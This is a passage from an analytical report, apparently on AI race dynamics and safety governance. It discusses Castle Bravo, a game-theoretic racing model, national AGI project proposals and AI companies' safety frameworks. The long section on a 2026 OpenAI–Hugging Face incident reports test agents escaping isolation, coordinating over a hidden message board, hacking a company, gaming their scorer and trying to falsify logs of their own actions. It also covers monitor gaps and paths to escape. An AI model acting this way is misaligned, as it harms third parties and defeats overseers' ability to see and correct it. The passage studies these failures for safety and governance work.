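$0.99 \times \frac{1}{3{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{97{,}000}$.

That is about 31 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

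### Castle Bravo

Scientists at Los Alamos made such a mistake with a hydrogen bomb when they misjudged how part of its fuel would behave. The United States detonated the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024) gives the planners' estimate as six megatons, and Ord gives it as five.

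According to *The Bravo Accident*, officials were also warned that light and variable winds at midnight raised the chance that fallout would land in the wrong place. The task force downgraded the outlook to "unfavorable" and moved its own ships 50 miles further out. Planners thought any debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the nearest inhabited atolls, Rongelap and Rongerik, and would be safe by then. The commander could have waited for better winds, but confirmed the order to fire at 6:45 a.m.

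The Nuclear Museum reports that radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles. It contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which nobody had noticed inside the security zone. One of the crew later died. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that fallout forced more than 230 people to leave three atolls and made Rongelap uninhabitable. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for up to 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

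Ord uses Bravo to cast doubt on the ignition review, because the scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo calculation and understood the physics better by 1954. The comparison is inexact because Bravo's designers needed an accurate prediction, which they missed by a factor of about 2.5, while the ignition analysis only had to show that the air would cool faster than a reaction could spread. It showed this even on assumptions that favoured ignition. But Ord is right that the scientists' confidence was not enough, since the Bravo team was also confident and its error harmed the islanders.

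### A model of racing

A simple mathematical model helps explain why sensible teams take risks when they believe they have a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

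Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. The team does not care who succeeds if $e = 0$, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if $e = 1$. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is small, a team can get ahead mainly by skipping precautions.

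Suppose two teams have $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so this adds 0.008 to its expected value. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut. They keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at $s = 0.5$. At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, although both teams would have been better off if neither had cut its safety.

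For any number of teams in this state of ignorance, the chance of disaster is

$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$ if $\mu < en$, and zero otherwise.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
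|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. Among five equal teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so a team loses less by cutting safety, while the advantage it gains stays the same. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

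More surprisingly, knowing how capable they and their rivals are gives teams two reasons to take extra risks. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats precautions purely as a delay, whereas some safety work makes an AI system more reliable and therefore more useful. It also assumes that the first team to finish wins a decisive prize, and it leaves out regulators and binding agreements. The value of $e$ may matter most. Someone who thinks an AI disaster could kill everyone should presumably put $e$ well below 1, and two ignorant teams with $e = 0.5$ take no risk. Finally, the model assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds and never drifts into taking more risk than it chose. Real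 managers who underestimate the danger would probably skip more precautions.

Hatz also describes a later model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

The Manhattan Project does not fit the result about information well. Ord describes how, in 1942, American scientists who knew little about German work feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material. By mid-1943 some of them were studying how to make such a weapon themselves, and they stopped once further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it. Ignorance had made the Americans more dangerous, but information could have made the Germans more dangerous too, since they would very likely have expanded their programme in 1942 if they had known about the American one.

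The model leaves out this kind of mistake because its teams always know how many rivals they have. Suppose $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, and a team has no rivals but believes it has one. It would choose full safety if it knew the truth, but instead it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

### Proposals for a national AI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. He argued that tight security would protect America's lead over China, and that a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe.

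The race model partly supports the argument about a lead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, so a bigger lead allows more caution. Aschenbrenner also expected openly available models to fall far behind, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese ones trailed the leading American models by only about three to six months, which leaves the leader little room for caution.

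By late 2026 the government had not started such a project, and private companies still ran the leading American programmes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In January 2025 the government cancelled a rule that made companies report their plans to train the largest models and the results of certain safety tests. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to apply AI to scientific research and did not take over the companies' work on frontier models.

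The government may already have the legal means to centralise development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and to control scarce supplies. The government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, but it is unclear whether Congress and the courts would allow this.

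*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a national race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Many supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if they are right, a rival that was losing would have a strong reason to attack before the race ended. Haste would also make it more likely that a government lost control of its system, which would be disastrous with one that powerful. Even if the winning government kept control, the people who commanded the system might be able to override their country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer that both hold back if it could verify that the other was doing so.

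This argument is strong against anyone who accepts the belief about military advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects a smaller advantage, but that person also has less reason to race. Verification is the harder problem. Groves kept going partly because he could not rule out a secret programme, and an AI programme could be easier to hide than the factories needed for a bomb.

Supporters of a single project can reply that companies are already racing one another and that the government could end that contest by merging them. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. With $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ and no information, the chance of disaster is 83% with five American companies and one foreign rival, and 50% if the five companies merge. Ord also sees promise in mergers, because he doubts that the United States could have finished the bomb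 during the war without the British programme, but that is evidence that mergers make a project faster, not safer.

A merger could also increase enmity by turning a commercial contest into a military one. By the same formula, three companies with $e = 0.5$ have a 33% chance of disaster, while two governments with $e = 1$ have a 50% chance. These numbers are only illustrations, but having fewer competitors is not necessarily safer if they are more hostile. A state monopoly could also end up like the Soviet programmes, where nobody outside could correct their mistakes.

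Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a centralised project, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed list. Either staff or leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would need to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project from training a new model. The plan also includes auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, limits on using AI to automate the project's own research, and work on ways to verify international agreements.

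The proposed channel for dissent would address what happened to Szilard's petition. Someone would have to resolve each objection, and a representative could argue it so the objector stayed anonymous. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

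Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to have a plan from the start for what they would do after winning, one that respects other countries' sovereignty. Nuclear history suggests that rivals may not trust such a plan. In the research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because the proposal looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

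The project's leaders would stay willing to abandon the race if they found they could not build AGI safely. They would also need a rule for what to do if the rival turns out not to be racing, the situation Rotblat faced. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division to track other countries' progress, but Groves had an intelligence group too, and he decided for himself that the evidence was not good enough. A body outside the project could better judge whether the race was real, particularly if the leaders had already stated what evidence would persuade them to slow down.

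## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden activity in late May and received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but each time the work continued or soon started again.

The case is unusually well documented, though mostly by OpenAI, whose decisions are in question. The company published a technical report with a detailed timeline on 26 August and summarised it the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. The public record gives clear dates but, unlike the inquiry into *Challenger*,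 leaves the reasons for the company's decisions partly to guesswork.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide which safeguards a model needs. To measure a model's full ability, staff switch off the filters that stop customers from using it to hack. The models worked as agents, so they could take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the open internet. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy.

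Between May and July, agents got past this isolation several times, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and reached the internet.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that evaluations ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). The reason for switching off the filters does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have changed the test results.

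OpenAI later ran its current monitors on records of the incident and concluded that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had improved the monitors with this incident in mind before this test, so the July version might have done worse.

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives a warning about security during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times article republished as The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). A Chinese summary of the same article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that the emails concerned poor monitoring of the newest models and that the two employees saw no extra controls afterwards. Staff told the Times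 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. A spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously.

If the Times account is right, this was a clear case of production pressure, because the executives knew about the gap in general terms and put the schedule first.

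### Six weeks of warnings

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The team could have asked for a pause or reported this to the people who handle security incidents. Whatever the team did, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board nearly six weeks later, according to OpenAI.

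On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents using an internal server as a message board. They had enough evidence to stop the test, which would have caused OpenAI some delay, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.

Their reasons are not public, but two explanations seem plausible. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. Turner would have called this a decoy. Staff may also have grown used to such events. The employee who spoke to Booth said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and that the company always tried to patch the holes. NASA's engineers had similarly come to treat foam strikes as a familiar problem to repair between flights.

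A clearer warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy activity crashed the internal server. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a replacement server. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

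The response was quick and fairly thorough for a faulty server. But the leaders in charge treated the problem as a software flaw, when the larger danger was that OpenAI's own models had attacked the software. They could have kept the tests off until they understood what the agents had been doing for the previous week. They could also have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, as both the May team and the 27 June responders had. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which was the most obvious sign of the deeper problem. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

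The executives who answered the emails had heard the warning and put the schedule first. The response leaders who restarted the tests lacked facts that their own colleagues had, which is structural secrecy. Better reporting would therefore have helped the response leaders, but it would have done little to prevent the executives' failure.

All three of OpenAI's alerts, including the one that finally exposed the incident on 19 July, came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the second came on a holiday weekend. None of the accounts suggests that thin staffing affected the decisions. But a company that leaves agents running through the weekend needs weekend staff with the authority to stop them.

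### The break-in and its discovery

Hugging Face's engineers traced the first hostile action to 9 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in all, most of which failed.

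Hugging Face's security team ended the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attack's last action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the team had cut off network access. The company announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and that it had reported the matter to the police, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

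OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask, as a customer, whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data. The announcement described a swarm of AI agents, and OpenAI had been running thousands of hacking agents that weekend, so it could have searched its own records then, although the connection is easier to see in hindsight because criminals can run AI agents too. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were gaining access to the company's own research systems.

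Shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the internal server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. From then on, teams reported regularly to OpenAI's executives. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, although Booth notes that no law required it to.

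Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. On 23 July staff reported that they had ended all work involving its family of models. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model. On 29 July, 64 days after the first sighting in May, they shut down another version they had since found still running.

A wider review of training and testing led OpenAI to notify dozens of other organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of the company's September update. Some models had bypassed other companies' access controls, and some had posted unwanted material on outside websites. OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, calls the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident of this kind the company has found.

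### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who must be told about misaligned behaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

Its most important change gives responders 30 minutes to show that an alert of the highest severity is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

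The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had established that the alert was genuine. But it would have applied only if someone had rated an alert about network probing among the most severe. A company under pressure could keep the rule but give fewer alerts that rating, the kind of drift Barkett and colleagues describe. Outsiders could check for this if OpenAI published how many alerts it gives each severity rating and how many lead to a pause.

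### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study what the agents had done: METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

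OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small fraction took part. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 20,000 agents are running and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a forbidden channel. The chance that at least one will do so is

$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$.

A company that had tested 3,000 such agents one at a time would have had a 74% chance of seeing no problem. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare behaviour becomes likely at this scale. The arithmetic for shuttle flights also assumed that one flight could not affect another, but here, once one agent had set up the message board, hundreds of others could find it and build on its work.

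### What the outside review could examine

Three researchers did the review, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI limited the reviewers to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they could not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, or whether OpenAI's investigation and remedies were adequate. The agreement therefore left out most of the management questions, including why staff let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July.

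OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the reviewers could always describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in writing and editing. They stand by their findings, but a body with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that risk.

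Jackson and Ford add that the reviewers never got access to the research model and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The reviewers' understanding changed considerably on the last visit, when OpenAI gave them fuller records. A report based on the first visit alone would probably have been misleading.

Even so, the review corrected OpenAI's description of the agents as looking for answers to the test. The reviewers concluded that most of the attackers already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that their cheating would go undetected. These agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer. The reviewers could learn this only by reading the agents' reasoning, and they had about 1,300 complete records of it.

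However, this was a weak form of assurance by the standard set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how executives make safety decisions, but OpenAI excluded that subject. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later dismissed three safety researchers who had been involved in the investigation.

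### Misaligned models or bad management

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to misalignment. It identifies four patterns: agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but then joined in, while others refused. The company also blames its missing safeguards and its handling of early warnings.

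Its two documents differ slightly on that last point. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject the emphasis on misalignment. They summarise a report published by Princeton University's technology policy centre that treats the incident as a case of "model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held responsible. In their view, a model has no intentions of its own, and its behaviour follows from the goals, permissions and limits people give it. They go through the same 64 days and find a management decision at each step. They warn that investigators who first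 ask why the model behaved as it did may end up making the company's defence for it.

Their chronology is mostly sound, but it wrongly dates the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to 27 June. Wijk and colleagues counted them on a later board, after the tests had restarted. The mistake makes the June decision look worse than it was, because the responders had not seen activity on that scale.

The break-in required both misaligned agents and management failures. A well-behaved model taking the same test under the same weak monitoring would have given up on the impossible tasks without breaking in. If staff had ended the test on 27 June or monitored it properly, the misaligned agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July.

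OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the misalignment, which favours Nguyen and colleagues. The company trained the model. It found afterwards that a certain kind of cheating had become more common during one training run, and that the training had rewarded it. It also chose the tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

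$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$.

A test of a model's limits needs some tasks that no model has solved yet, and testers can't always tell which ones are impossible. But OpenAI could have let agents report broken tasks and rewarded them for stopping, as it now plans to do.

Nguyen and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that talk of misalignment mainly helps the company. Misalignment is a poor excuse in court, and inside a company it can be a good reason to stop. OpenAI first understood the incident as a security problem, so it repaired the server and restarted the tests. If the response leaders had concluded on 5 July that the model itself was misaligned, repairing the server would not have been enough, and they would have had to keep the model switched off.

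Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. His complaint also has some merit. The employee who spoke to Booth said that it is impossible to patch every hole a creative model might find, and that the company was "nowhere near" solving misalignment. If the employee is right, good management would have prevented this incident but would not be certain to prevent the next one.

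Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. This is correct in that staff stopped the tests within hours of understanding what was happening. Because people could still stop the system, the episode does not meet this report's definition of loss of control, although some observers have called it the first real case. OpenAI did lose track of what its models were doing, which is how a loss of control could begin.

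### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. Booth reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model had gained access it should not have had. The company found out when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into real systems during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies.

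Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the company, explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The models' behaviour was more excusable than that of OpenAI's agents, some of which had noted that they were attacking a real company. Both developers wrongly believed that their tests were isolated from the outside world.

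Four rival companies had the same kind of accident within a few months, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's managers. All four were testing increasingly capable models in environments the models could escape. METR had also documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log every such incident and investigate the worst ones in depth.

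On the public evidence, OpenAI received more warnings before its serious breach than the other companies did. The Times also found that it had the most incidents of this kind, more than a dozen, including attempts to get into US government websites. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the research group AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that the company's controls were poor and its training careless, but that its rivals were not much better. The comparison is limited because OpenAI disclosed more, publishing a long timeline and letting outsiders read its agents' reasoning. The other companies may have missed warnings too, but less of their record is open to inspection.

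### What would have made it a catastrophe

The incident included every step of a pathway to catastrophe except the last, large-scale harm. According to Booth, California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Nothing in the published accounts suggests harm near either threshold.

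A different target is the most obvious thing that could have made the incident worse. The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material related to their test. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The agents could have hurt people without wanting to. Hundreds of them were trying things at once on live systems, most of their attempts failed, and at OpenAI they crashed a server by using it too heavily. The same clumsiness in a power grid's control system could cut off electricity.

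As an AI company, Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared. It used AI to detect the intrusion and analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. When commercial models refused to process the attack data, its engineers ran a freely available model on their own machines. A regional hospital probably could not have done the same, and an attack on one might have lasted for weeks.

A third difference is that the model ran only on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could end the incident by shutting down every copy, though even that took until 29 July. If agents had copied the model to computers outside the company, staff could not have shut those copies down. By 19 July the agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and held hundreds of its secrets, so copying the model out would have been easier than in May. It would still have required agents that were trying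 to keep running, and these were mostly trying to get a better score on a test.

None of these differences depends on worse management. The same unmonitored test, advice on 27 June and restart on 7 July could have come before a much larger disaster. OpenAI's managers can take little credit for the limited damage because they did not choose the target, prepare the victim or know what the agents were trying to achieve.

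Concealment might matter most in future. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. He says that the successful attempts he and his colleagues saw were small and easy to notice, and that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The history of the alerts supports that worry, because a more careful model might not have triggered any of them. OpenAI's staff received the first because agents were probing the network noisily, the second because agents had overloaded a server, and the third because agents were using accounts in an unusual way.

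## How far AI companies have restrained themselves, 2023 to 2026

According to the New York Times, OpenAI's executives responded to a security warning before the July 2026 breach by insisting on the test schedule. In September the company gave up a model it had planned to release within weeks because of how the model behaved in tests. Companies can easily keep internal checks that require no sacrifice. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic faced several decisions in which caution risked losing them money, time or their competitive position, and the results were mixed.

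### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, not to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

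The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but the staff could have left for Microsoft, and the board would then have been running a company with almost no employees. Any later board that wants to stop a profitable project has to expect the same threat.

It is less clear that the directors acted out of concern for safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusion of a law firm's review, which attributed the affair to a breakdown in trust rather than worry about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the dispute was partly about whether the board could oversee safety at all. The directors also made their defeat more likely by explaining so little, since employees had no stated reason to side with them.

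### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

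OpenAI's executives decided who got computing power, so the team could only complain or leave. Leike went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. His public resignation put some pressure on OpenAI, but the company also lost a well-informed internal critic.

OpenAI had also been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after reporters published them. No internal body had stopped the practice before then.

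### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is supposed to settle such disputes in advance. The company names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and staff test each new model against it. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards, such as filters on users' requests or better protection against theft, before going further. Someone must judge whether the tests and safeguards are good enough, and someone may be able to grant an exception.

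Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Executives can overrule the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced in September 2023, uses levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The chief executive and a designated officer have made the main decisions under it. Both companies can rewrite their own frameworks and have done so repeatedly.

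### Revisions in both directions

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the decision, and it would still keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the severe risks that the framework tracks.

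A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its next safety level. It had not established that the model had reached that level's threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Like SUBSAFE, this approach puts the burden of proof on showing safety. But days earlier Anthropic had relaxed the same level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that run its models.

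The largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It argued that stopping alone while rivals continued would not make the world safer. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was ahead of its rivals and also saw a significant risk of catastrophe, and it began publishing regular risk reports.

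OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules after the breaches of summer 2026. OpenAI introduced the monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule. Anthropic's main step, in September, was to grant outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). By November, Anthropic had also decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models.

OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's dropped promise both look like drift by the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, because each responded to competitors. The rules that followed the breaches look like learning. However, "drift" does not quite describe Anthropic's decision, because the company made the trade-off knowingly and openly, and gave its reasons.

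The promise Anthropic dropped had bound the company in advance, as an error budget does. Since February, the company's restraint has depended mostly on what its executives think at the time.

### Two models held back

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

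Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Neither measures the kind of dangerous capability that the framework's thresholds describe, so OpenAI seems to have held the model to a standard beyond its written one.

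OpenAI did give something up with this decision, since it had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product within weeks. But the loss was fairly small, because customers already had a model released a month earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company also had reason to fear another scandal. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI had just disclosed a further escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months.

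Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for longer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the company first had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partner organisations that were using the models to defend against hackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially.

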